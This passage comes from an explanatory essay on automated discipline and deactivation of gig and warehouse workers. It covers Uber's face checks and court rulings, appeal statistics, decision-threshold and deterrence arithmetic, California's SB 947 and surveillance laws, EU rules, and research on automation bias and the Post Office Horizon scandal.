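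Uber said that its checks include "robust human review", but according to Biometric Update, Manjang argued that Uber Eats had not used people for his checks, though it did for other accounts. He also argued that closing accounts without a final human check was indirect discrimination, meaning a general practice that puts one group at a disadvantage. The Independent's *Uber Eats driver wins payout over discriminatory facial recognition checks* reports that Uber also denied that automated face verification had caused his "temporary loss of access". That denial is hard to reconcile with the message about mismatches. But the two sides settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided who was right, and the payout does not prove that the software was biased.

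Tests of other face-recognition software make bias plausible. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared many algorithms and found that they accepted the wrong person ten to a hundred times as often in some groups as in others. The error that can harm an honest courier is failing to recognise the right person. Its rate varied less between groups, usually by a factor of under three. With poorer photographs, taken at border crossings, this error was generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Selfies that couriers take in poor light may be worse still.

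Delivery workers in the United States, including migrants from West Africa and Türkiye, reported losing their accounts for reasons that included failing face checks after changing their appearance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Workers can guard against this only if they know in advance that a change such as a new beard can affect the check.

People who rent an account can get round the check more easily by having its owner take the selfie. From 29 April 2024, Uber added in-person checks, in which trained staff may approach couriers arriving at a restaurant and ask to verify their identity. These checks cost far more than a selfie, but the account's owner can't pass one remotely for the renter, and staff can allow for changes in appearance, such as a new beard.

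### Accounts closed for suspected fraud or low ratings

Platforms also deactivate people for suspected misconduct. Uber's systems have suspended drivers on suspicion of taking detours to inflate fares, or of accepting trips they never meant to complete. Either can defraud the passenger or the company. But the proxy for a dishonest detour is a long route, and a driver may also take a long route because a road is closed or the passenger wants to stop at a cash machine.

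Four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

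The court of appeal examined the deactivations more closely in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than a symbolic act, and that the judges had no examples of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. Although all four men had gone through the same process on paper, the court found that three of the deactivations were solely automated. The fourth was not, because Uber had interviewed the driver, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

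The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions so they could check its accuracy. According to WageIndicator, it held in a companion case about other drivers' data that information must be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision. Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold it. That October, a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

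The Dutch Data Protection Authority later fined Uber a much larger sum, €825 million, over deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (August 2026). The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent removals for low ratings.

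Uber plans to appeal. It says that the suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, that number excludes drivers suspended over suspected fraud, and nobody has published the total. Still, if most suspensions lasted only a day or two, the harm was much smaller than it would seem from a count of closed accounts.

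Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, partly because Foodinho had no adequate way to check that its algorithm rated couriers accurately and fairly, and couriers had no adequate way to contest the results. The second case began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 and the company sent an automatic message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The message was an extreme false positive from a system that had evidently detected a problem with the account but had no category for a courier's death. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million and barred it from using face recognition to verify couriers' identities.

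American workers report smaller failures of the same kind. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) describes the case of Sandra C., who shopped for the delivery company Shipt in Austin, Texas. In November 2020 the company emailed her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course on punctuality. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. She took the course anyway because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more to get her account back.

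Sandra was falsely flagged twice, and the second flag came from the remedy for the first. Taking the course also made the first flag look correct. Anyone counting appeals would find none from her, and might record her as a late worker who had improved with training.

Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023. Forty had been deactivated, and nearly half of those said the company eventually cleared them. A third of the deactivated workers said they got no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal. The sample was not random, so these shares may not hold for all platform workers in Texas.

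The group takes the cleared cases as a sign of a high error rate. These cases do suggest that many deactivations were wrong, but a fairly accurate system could produce the same result. With the invented figures from earlier, half of all flags would be false if the software wrongly flagged just under 1% of innocent checks. Platforms could therefore be right that errors are rare even if workers are right that deactivations are often mistakes.

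Workers protect themselves mainly by collecting evidence or staying quiet about problems. Lucy M., who delivered for Favor, sent the company photographs and location data to prove that she had completed an order. She got her account back after a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent. Some drivers also buy dashboard cameras. Researchers who held focus groups with drivers in Seattle found that fear of deactivation led drivers to underreport unsafe incidents (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*). A platform that removes drivers to keep passengers safe may therefore learn less about which passengers are dangerous.

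### Whose losses set the threshold

A platform that suspects a driver faces the same choice as the labellers in the dress-code experiment, between a wrong accusation and a missed breach. If a false positive costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, removing the driver is the better choice only when the probability of a breach, *p*, is high enough:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Whether a platform removes a driver it suspects of fraud depends on whose costs it counts. Suppose that missing a fraud costs the platform 90, and that wrongly removing a driver costs it 10, since others are waiting to take the work. The wrongly removed driver loses a further 800 in earnings. If the fraud would endanger passengers, missing it might cost them another 7,200.

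| Losses that count | *F* | *M* | Remove the driver when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The platform's and the driver's | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| The platform's, the driver's and the passengers' | 810 | 7,290 | 10% |

In the earlier example, a flag had a 32% chance of being right. A platform that counts only its own losses would remove all 293 flagged drivers, even if nobody there was careless or malicious. Wrongly removing the 198 innocent drivers would cost it 1,980, while ignoring the flags would cost it 8,550. It also wouldn't pay to investigate the flags at 20 a case, because that would cost 5,860 and save at most 1,980. The innocent drivers would lose 158,400 in total.

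The last row of the table gives the best reason for quick suspensions. A credible report of assault may justify blocking a driver at once, on evidence that would be far too weak for a suspected detour. A platform that requires the same level of evidence for both will be too harsh on fare disputes or too slow to act on violence. It could also reduce the harm to wrongly suspended drivers by paying drivers while it investigates.

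Compensating wrongly removed drivers would raise the platform's threshold for removing a driver. Washington State requires platforms to compensate deactivated drivers based on their earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation. Nagaraj Rao and Monroy-Hernández (2025) spent six months with the state's largest union of ride-hailing drivers building FareShare, a tool that calculates the lost pay. If every wrongly removed driver recovered the full 800, the platform's threshold would rise from 10% to 90%. If only one in eight did, the expected payout would be 100 and the threshold would be 55%. A tool that makes claims easier may therefore raise the threshold for all drivers, including those who never use it.

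### Punishing the honest weakens deterrence

A platform might defend a low threshold on the grounds that it frightens people into behaving. The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 why that can backfire. Suppose a driver could gain *g* by padding a fare, and the penalty is *f*. An honest driver gets punished by mistake with probability *a*, and a cheat escapes with probability *b*. The honest driver's expected penalty is *af* and the cheat's is (1 − *b*)*f*. Honesty pays only if the difference between the two is greater than the gain:

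(1 − *a* − *b*)*f* > *g*

If the penalty is 100, the gain from cheating is 40 and half of all cheats escape, cheating raises a driver's expected penalty by 50, so honesty is the better choice. If the platform also punishes a fifth of its honest drivers, cheating raises the expected penalty by only 30 and becomes the better choice. Wrongful penalties weaken the incentive to be honest exactly as much as missed breaches at the same rate, because they take away part of what a driver gains by being honest.

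At error rates of 2% and 5%, the penalty would keep 93% of its deterrent effect, so errors in a single check do little harm. But errors build up over many shifts. If one flag were enough to close an account, 63% of the honest drivers in the earlier example would lose theirs within 200 shifts, and the penalty would keep only 37% of its deterrent effect even if the system caught every cheat.

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested the theory on 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. Each student started with €10 and could take another €10 from an anonymous partner. The fine was also €10. The researchers varied how often honest players were fined and thieves went unpunished, and told the players the odds. In the first study, 48 students made the choice under every condition, while the other 144 made it only once, in the second study.

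| Chance that an honest player pays the fine | Chance that a thief escapes it | Stole, first study | Stole, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29% | Not tested |
| 25% | 25% | 77% | Not tested |
| 0 | 50% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 87% | 92% |

Wrongful fines encouraged theft at least as much as missed thefts did, and in the second study significantly more. The gap disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money the students started with, so that stealing was worth about the same to players facing either kind of error. Wrongful fines meant that even honest players risked ending up with nothing, and the students seem to have stolen more because they disliked that risk, rather than out of resentment.

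The game was set up so that any error made stealing profitable, because without errors a thief's €10 gain was cancelled by a €10 penalty. A driver's penalty is usually much larger than the gain from one padded fare. The game also punished half of the honest players, an error rate no employer would admit to. The experiment supports the direction of Png's argument but doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

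The argument doesn't fit every case. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Henrik Lando's 2006 point that some errors concern *who* did something. If a parcel disappears and the platform blames the wrong courier, that courier would have faced the same risk whether or not he stole parcels himself, so the error gives him no extra reason to steal. Isaac Ehrlich had noted earlier that onlookers may mistake a wrongful punishment for a deserved one and become more careful. That depends on their not knowing the truth, which drivers may learn from each other.

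Wrongful penalties make honest work less attractive, even where they don't encourage cheating. A driver who expects to eventually lose their account may leave for a job with a better appeals process.

### What successful appeals can't show

Appeals seem a good way to find out how often platforms wrongly deactivate workers. Seattle gave Uber and Lyft drivers a legal right to challenge deactivations in 2021. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluates the scheme, under which a union-run centre handled 1,420 cases between July 2021 and January 2023. Yoon-Hendricks reports that about 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back. Those who succeeded waited a median of 111 days, which at McDougall's $900 a week would come to over $14,000.

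The 80% is not an error rate. Over half of the cases concerned "minor" problems, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy instead of the original document. If a driver's licence has expired, the platform may be legally obliged to block the account, and restoring the account after the driver renews the licence does not correct a mistake. Other drivers in this group were victims of a real error, such as a false finding in an automated background check.

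Drivers who appeal also differ from those who don't. Drivers with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but some who could have won may not try because they don't speak English well or have found other work. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 drivers, 100 appeal and 80 win. If every win corrected a mistake and everyone else deserved removal, the platform was wrong in 8% of cases. If the drivers who didn't appeal had equally good cases, it was wrong in 80%. If half of the winners were reinstated because they had renewed a licence, not because the platform had made a mistake, the lower figure drops to 4%.

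A scheme's rules also affect its results. Washington State has since replaced Seattle's centre with a statewide one. Washington State L&I's *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* sets out which deactivations drivers can appeal, and excludes some serious allegations. The appeal success rate therefore doesn't measure how accurately platforms handle those allegations, which matter most.

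A New York drivers' guild claims an even higher rate. It told Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the number and said it might include old cases. Late vehicle inspections and missing paperwork were again common, and the guild said false accusations by passengers were harder to overturn.

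Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Schwartz and her colleagues found that platforms in Seattle deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour regained their accounts more often. They concluded that platforms were removing drivers of colour more often over problems that could be resolved. Lyft called the method flawed because the researchers looked only at the centre's cases and ignored other ways of asking for a review. This is a fair reason to question the size of the gap, but it doesn't explain why there was a gap.

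Since February 2025, some platform workers in Australia have been able to challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, a national employment tribunal. Umair Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, had made over 5,856 deliveries for Uber Eats with no recorded complaint about a defective order, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. Uber removed him in July 2025, after automated warnings, because his satisfaction rating had fallen below the 85% minimum. In April 2026 the commission ruled on appeal that this was unfair, ordered Uber to reactivate him and found that he should get lost pay. The flag may have been calculated correctly, but the commission objected to how Uber used it. In Seattle, Uber's own policy rules out deactivating anyone solely over a figure derived from customer ratings.

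In the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber had already restored the driver's account by the time of the ruling, so much of the remaining dispute was about his lost pay. Another driver, with twelve complaints against him, won partly because Uber had not followed the official code for deactivations, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant*. A driver can win on that ground even if some of the complaints were true. Fair Work Mate also reports that a third driver argued that the three complaints about his driving were biased, and lost. Drivers won three of these four cases, but that is too few to estimate how often deactivations are reversed, and the rulings exclude disputes that settled early.

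To measure errors properly, someone would have to investigate a random sample of all deactivations, including those that nobody appealed. Seattle may eventually have the records to start from. Its newer law for app-based workers took effect in January 2025 and requires companies to report certain records every quarter, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the law by Uber and Instacart in March 2026.

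## Laws that limit automated discipline, and the evidence on human review

The Seattle drivers who won back their accounts typically waited more than three months. Such delays are a weakness of any appeal that starts after the sanction. Legislators have recently tried to regulate the disciplinary decision itself. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 947 limits automated discipline and dismissal, AB 1883 and AB 1331 limit surveillance, and SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff.

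SB 947 and its European counterparts rely on a person to check the software's output. Experiments suggest that people often miss the software's mistakes, especially when they have no other information.

### California's SB 947, clause by clause

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, covers "automated decision systems". These are processes based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. The definition excludes databases and tools for managing access. The law would probably cover a program that turned the returns depot's scan times into an "idle" flag, but not a plain list of those times.

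The law protects only employees. It doesn't cover most of California's app-based drivers and couriers, because a 2020 ballot measure lets platforms treat them as independent contractors.

Employers are forbidden outright from using a system to break labour, safety or civil rights laws, to infer characteristics such as an employee's religion or disability, or to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. Because the last clause says "and", an employer that used software to predict who would join a union, but did nothing with the list, could argue that it had not broken the clause.

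An employer's duties when disciplining or dismissing an employee depend on how heavily it relies on the system. The employer may not rely "solely" on the system. If it relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision and the employee must get a notice. If it relies on the system less than that, neither duty applies. The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a law firm's commentary on an earlier bill with the same wording, pointed out that employers had no clear guidance on how to distinguish the two.

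Suppose a manager dismisses a warehouse picker after reading a low productivity score, two warning letters that earlier scores had triggered, and a supervisor's note based on the same dashboard. The manager has consulted four documents, but all their information comes from one system. The employer could say that it weighed several kinds of evidence, though a court might disagree.

### What the reviewer must consult

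The reviewer may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it, or with other relevant information. The law's examples of other information include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. Because either source is enough, the reviewer doesn't have to look at any of this other information.

Rechecking the system's own data is useful only when the data are detailed enough to show what happened, as with the video of the Amazon driver scratching his beard. A reviewer who opens the depot's scan log will see the same gap that triggered the flag and confirm it without learning that the conveyor had jammed.

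In the invented driver-check example, 10,000 checks produced 95 true flags and 198 false ones. Suppose reviewers ask each flagged worker for an explanation, check it against maintenance records, and then uphold 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones.

| How the reviewer checks | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Chance that an upheld flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the log that produced the flag | 95 | 198 | 32% |
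| Looks for separate evidence | 86 | 20 | 81% |

Both employers could tell a court that a human had corroborated every decision. According to a committee analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer "to conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. That requirement would have ruled out the cheaper method.

Under the final text, the employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it. A reviewer who happened to know about the jam could stop the dismissal by calling the scan log incomplete. But the law doesn't require the reviewer to have training, enough time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal, and it doesn't require anyone to hear the worker's side.

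### Notice and penalties

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. The notice must include four things:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system
- that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- whom to contact for more information, and the right to a description of the employee's own data
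- that the employer may not retaliate

The notice doesn't have to give the reasons for the decision or show the system's output. An employee who asks gets a "meaningful, objective description" of the data, which could be much less than the data themselves. The law creates no right of appeal.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Workers can complain to the commissioner but cannot sue under the law. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have let them sue for damages. If an employer had a one in twenty chance of being caught skipping a review, the expected penalty would be $25, less than an hour of a manager's time costs. Enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal costs in court, so a large employer that skipped thousands of reviews would risk more.

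One clause helps workers considerably because it puts the burden of proof on the employer, who holds nearly all the evidence. Once someone shows that a system was used to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Earlier drafts covered discipline, termination and deactivation. Legislators then deleted deactivation from the other provisions, but this clause still includes it and omits termination. An employer might therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover a dismissal that wasn't disciplinary, such as one for low output.

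SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It exempts some aerospace and defence work that federal rules or contracts govern. A union can waive it in a collective agreement if the agreement includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

### The bill that failed in 2025

Newsom had vetoed SB 7, a broader bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, in October 2025. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) has the version that reached the governor.

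| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days before a new system starts | None |
| Decisions that need review | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| What the reviewer consults | The output and any other relevant information | The system's own data or other information |
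| If the output can't be corroborated | No rule | The employer may not use it |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No limit |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the past 12 months | A description |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once use is shown |

The signed law is narrower than SB 7 in most respects, but its ban on uncorroborated outputs and its burden of proof are new. SB 7 would have done more for people like Umair Ayyub, the Canberra courier whom Uber removed over his satisfaction rating, because it covered contractors and restricted the use of ratings.

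In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. He thought restricting customer ratings would take away a useful way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding more.

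Business groups had made similar arguments. *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, warned that the bill regulated low-risk uses, that requests for data would overwhelm employers, and that any mistake would bring costly penalties. The first point was fair, since an employer would have had to give 30 days' notice of software that only scheduled shifts. The complaint about penalties is less convincing because each would have been $500, though the total could have been large if an employer made the same mistake with many workers.

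SB 947 dropped the requirements for advance notice and copies of data, but the chamber still opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties, as Xinhua reported. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of workers' right to sue but objected that the bill was still too broad and overlapped with existing regulations.

The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, set a stricter test for human involvement than SB 947 does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves those rules in force for businesses that the state's privacy law covers, so an employer that meets only SB 947's standard could still fail the agency's test for meaningful human involvement.

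### Emotions, brain signals and bathrooms

The two surveillance laws avoid the problem of review because they forbid an employer to gather or produce certain information for any purpose. Like the French ruling on how long Amazon could keep its scan data, they don't require anyone to judge a particular worker's case.

AB 1883 bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) adds that the ban does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". This clause could simply confirm that ordinary safety cameras remain legal, or it could exempt any emotion-reading tool that an employer calls a safety measure, such as a camera meant to detect angry drivers.

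The law is also unclear about monitoring friendliness. A system that counts how often a cashier says "please" does not infer her feelings, but one that scores the warmth of her voice might. Its vendor could still claim that it rates how she sounds to customers, not how she feels.

The EU has a similar ban with much larger penalties. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Offenders can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that looks for anger in the text of an email is therefore outside the ban, according to the European Commission's guidelines. California's AB 1883 is broader on this point because it isn't limited to biometric data.

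AB 1331 forbids employers from monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms and generally lets employees leave devices outside. But the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) allows an employer to check its surveillance tools for "the one-time entry and exit", which is enough to work out how long someone was inside. A warehouse could therefore obey AB 1331 and still count a bathroom visit as time off task, though California's separate quota law should protect a worker who needed the break.

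AB 1883 and AB 1331 carry penalties of up to $500 per violation. Neither bill specifies a start date, and *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* notes that California laws generally take effect on 1 January after they pass.

### What the laws leave out

Unions mostly celebrated. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, declared victory, though its president, Lorena Gonzalez, was more measured. She said workers had demanded that California lead in regulating AI at work, "and today, we see that begin to happen" (Newsroom America, *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections*, 2026). Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the laws a breakthrough but said there was much more to do (Merchant, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026).

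Two weeks later a coalition of research and labour groups published a report, *Bossware Comes to California*. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, the coalition found the laws not comprehensive enough and made four demands. Employers rather than algorithms should make decisions about workers, and workers should be able to appeal those decisions. Workers should know when and how employers use monitoring software, and be able to see and correct their data. The law should prohibit intrusive and harmful uses. Finally, it should protect all workers and give them the power to enforce their rights.

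The coalition is right that SB 947 has gaps. The bill grants part of the first demand but no appeal. It requires a description of the data but gives no right to correct them, and it does not cover contractors or provide for private lawsuits.

The report's evidence on how common monitoring is is weaker. It draws on the experiences of 25 Californian workers in industries including health care, warehousing, software and cleaning. Lansing concludes from it that bossware is widespread, especially the kind that collects biometric data. Twenty-five accounts can show that at least one employer uses a given tool and how it affects people, but not what share of California's workers are in the same position. The European survey of 70,000 people is much better suited to measuring how common monitoring is, and it found that the most intrusive practices were fairly rare.

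### The European rules

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps most of the protections that SB 947 leaves out. Its rules on algorithms apply to the self-employed as well as to employees.

The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms' automated systems from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, and from collecting data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. The systems may not predict whether someone will join a union, or infer characteristics such as race, health or migration status. Platforms also may not identify a worker by comparing biometric data with a database of many people. Face checks like Uber's can probably continue, because they compare a selfie only with the photo on the courier's own account.

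A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and must take steps to prevent a repeat, which may include changing or abandoning the system. If the depot were a platform, the conveyor worker's successful appeal would have to lead to a change in the depot's settings.

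The directive also requires platforms to employ enough reviewers with the competence, training and authority to override the system. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. These rules are much more specific than the data protection law under which judges in Amsterdam found Uber's reviews little more than symbolic.

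Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Even after that date, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the national law exists.

The AI Act treats an ordinary employer's AI system as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers or informs decisions about promotion and dismissal. Employers will have to tell workers about these systems and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee them. Developers will have to design the systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

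### Do reviewers catch the errors?

A law can require a reviewer to know about automation bias, but knowing about it may not be enough to overcome it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without help from a simulated AI. When the AI was unbiased or absent, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people did too, and when its bias was severe, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

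These participants were online volunteers with no job at stake, but professionals did no better in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025. The researchers gave 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany an AI's recommendations on whom to hire or lend to. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that didn't.

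Bias can be hard to spot in a single case, since the rejected candidate may have been the weaker one. An experiment with X-rays avoids this problem because the radiologists had the evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

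| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of those scans wrong. A manager who reviews flags between meetings would probably perform more like the group in the top row.

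Training may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who got sound advice throughout scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

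Improving the software could make human review worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 CVs each to assess, with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. This adds to the problem of rare breaches, because as a system becomes more reliable, its reviewers have fewer errors to find and less reason to look for them.

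### When people do correct the machine

People reviewing real cases sometimes do better than these experiments suggest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

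The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could form their own judgment. A reviewer who is given only a score and an "approve" button doesn't have the information to do that.

However, reviewers who overrule software more often do not necessarily make better decisions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation, and those who did so more often hired employees who left sooner. Similarly, an employer that simply told its reviewers to reject more flags might excuse more real breaches without punishing fewer innocent people.

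Human review seems to help when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the person was the more accurate of the two, and worse when the AI was. For many workplace flags, a supervisor who can walk over and look at the conveyor should be more accurate than the scanner, but a reviewer in another country who sees only the scanner's log has no such advantage.

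An employer could test its reviewers by slipping some flags it knows are false into their queue and counting how many they reject. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto baggage screeners' X-ray screens. None of the laws described here requires employers to run such a test.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found three approaches: banning decisions made solely by machine, requiring that people be free to overrule the machine, and requiring that their involvement be meaningful. All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he concluded that the evidence is against this assumption.

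Green worries more that human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a fully automated decision can adopt the same software, add a human reviewer and call it safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little chance of spotting the error.

He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

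Green wrote about governments, which voters can remove, unlike employers. A public vote on each warehouse's software is therefore hard to imagine, though a works council or a union could play part of that role. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to employers. SB 947 lets an employer tell a dismissed worker that a human corroborated the decision, but doesn't require the employer to show that its reviewers catch any errors.

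The Allegheny study is the best evidence against his argument, because it found people correcting a faulty system in real use. But the reviewers' evidence and authority seem to have made this possible, so the study doesn't support laws that don't guarantee them.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The worst known failure of human review at work involved Horizon, an accounting system that used no AI. The state-owned British Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. The company that became Fujitsu's British arm had built it. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated them as liable for it.

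Some of the shortfalls Horizon reported didn't exist, because it had bugs that could create them. Yet between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on its figures, for offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal.

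People made the decisions to prosecute. Auditors visited the branches, investigators interviewed the sub-postmasters, lawyers approved the charges, and judges and juries heard the cases. Nearly every case had several human reviewers by the standard of SB 947, but they failed for different reasons.

Many sub-postmasters lacked evidence because they could see the total on the screen but not the errors behind it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this access for years. Fujitsu could also supply detailed audit records, but the Post Office often didn't ask for them. Helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having trouble, so each sub-postmaster had reason to suspect a mistake or a thief in their own shop.

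Until 2000, English law required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. After that rule was repealed, courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Defendants had to produce this evidence, but it was in Fujitsu's files.

Others had evidence but not the power to act on it. Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. When she followed the helpline's instructions, a shortfall on her screen doubled. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had written that he could find no evidence of theft. She was afraid of going to prison, so she pleaded guilty to false accounting in exchange for the Post Office dropping the theft charge. SB 947 would improve on this because a reviewer's finding that the output is misleading would bind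 the employer.

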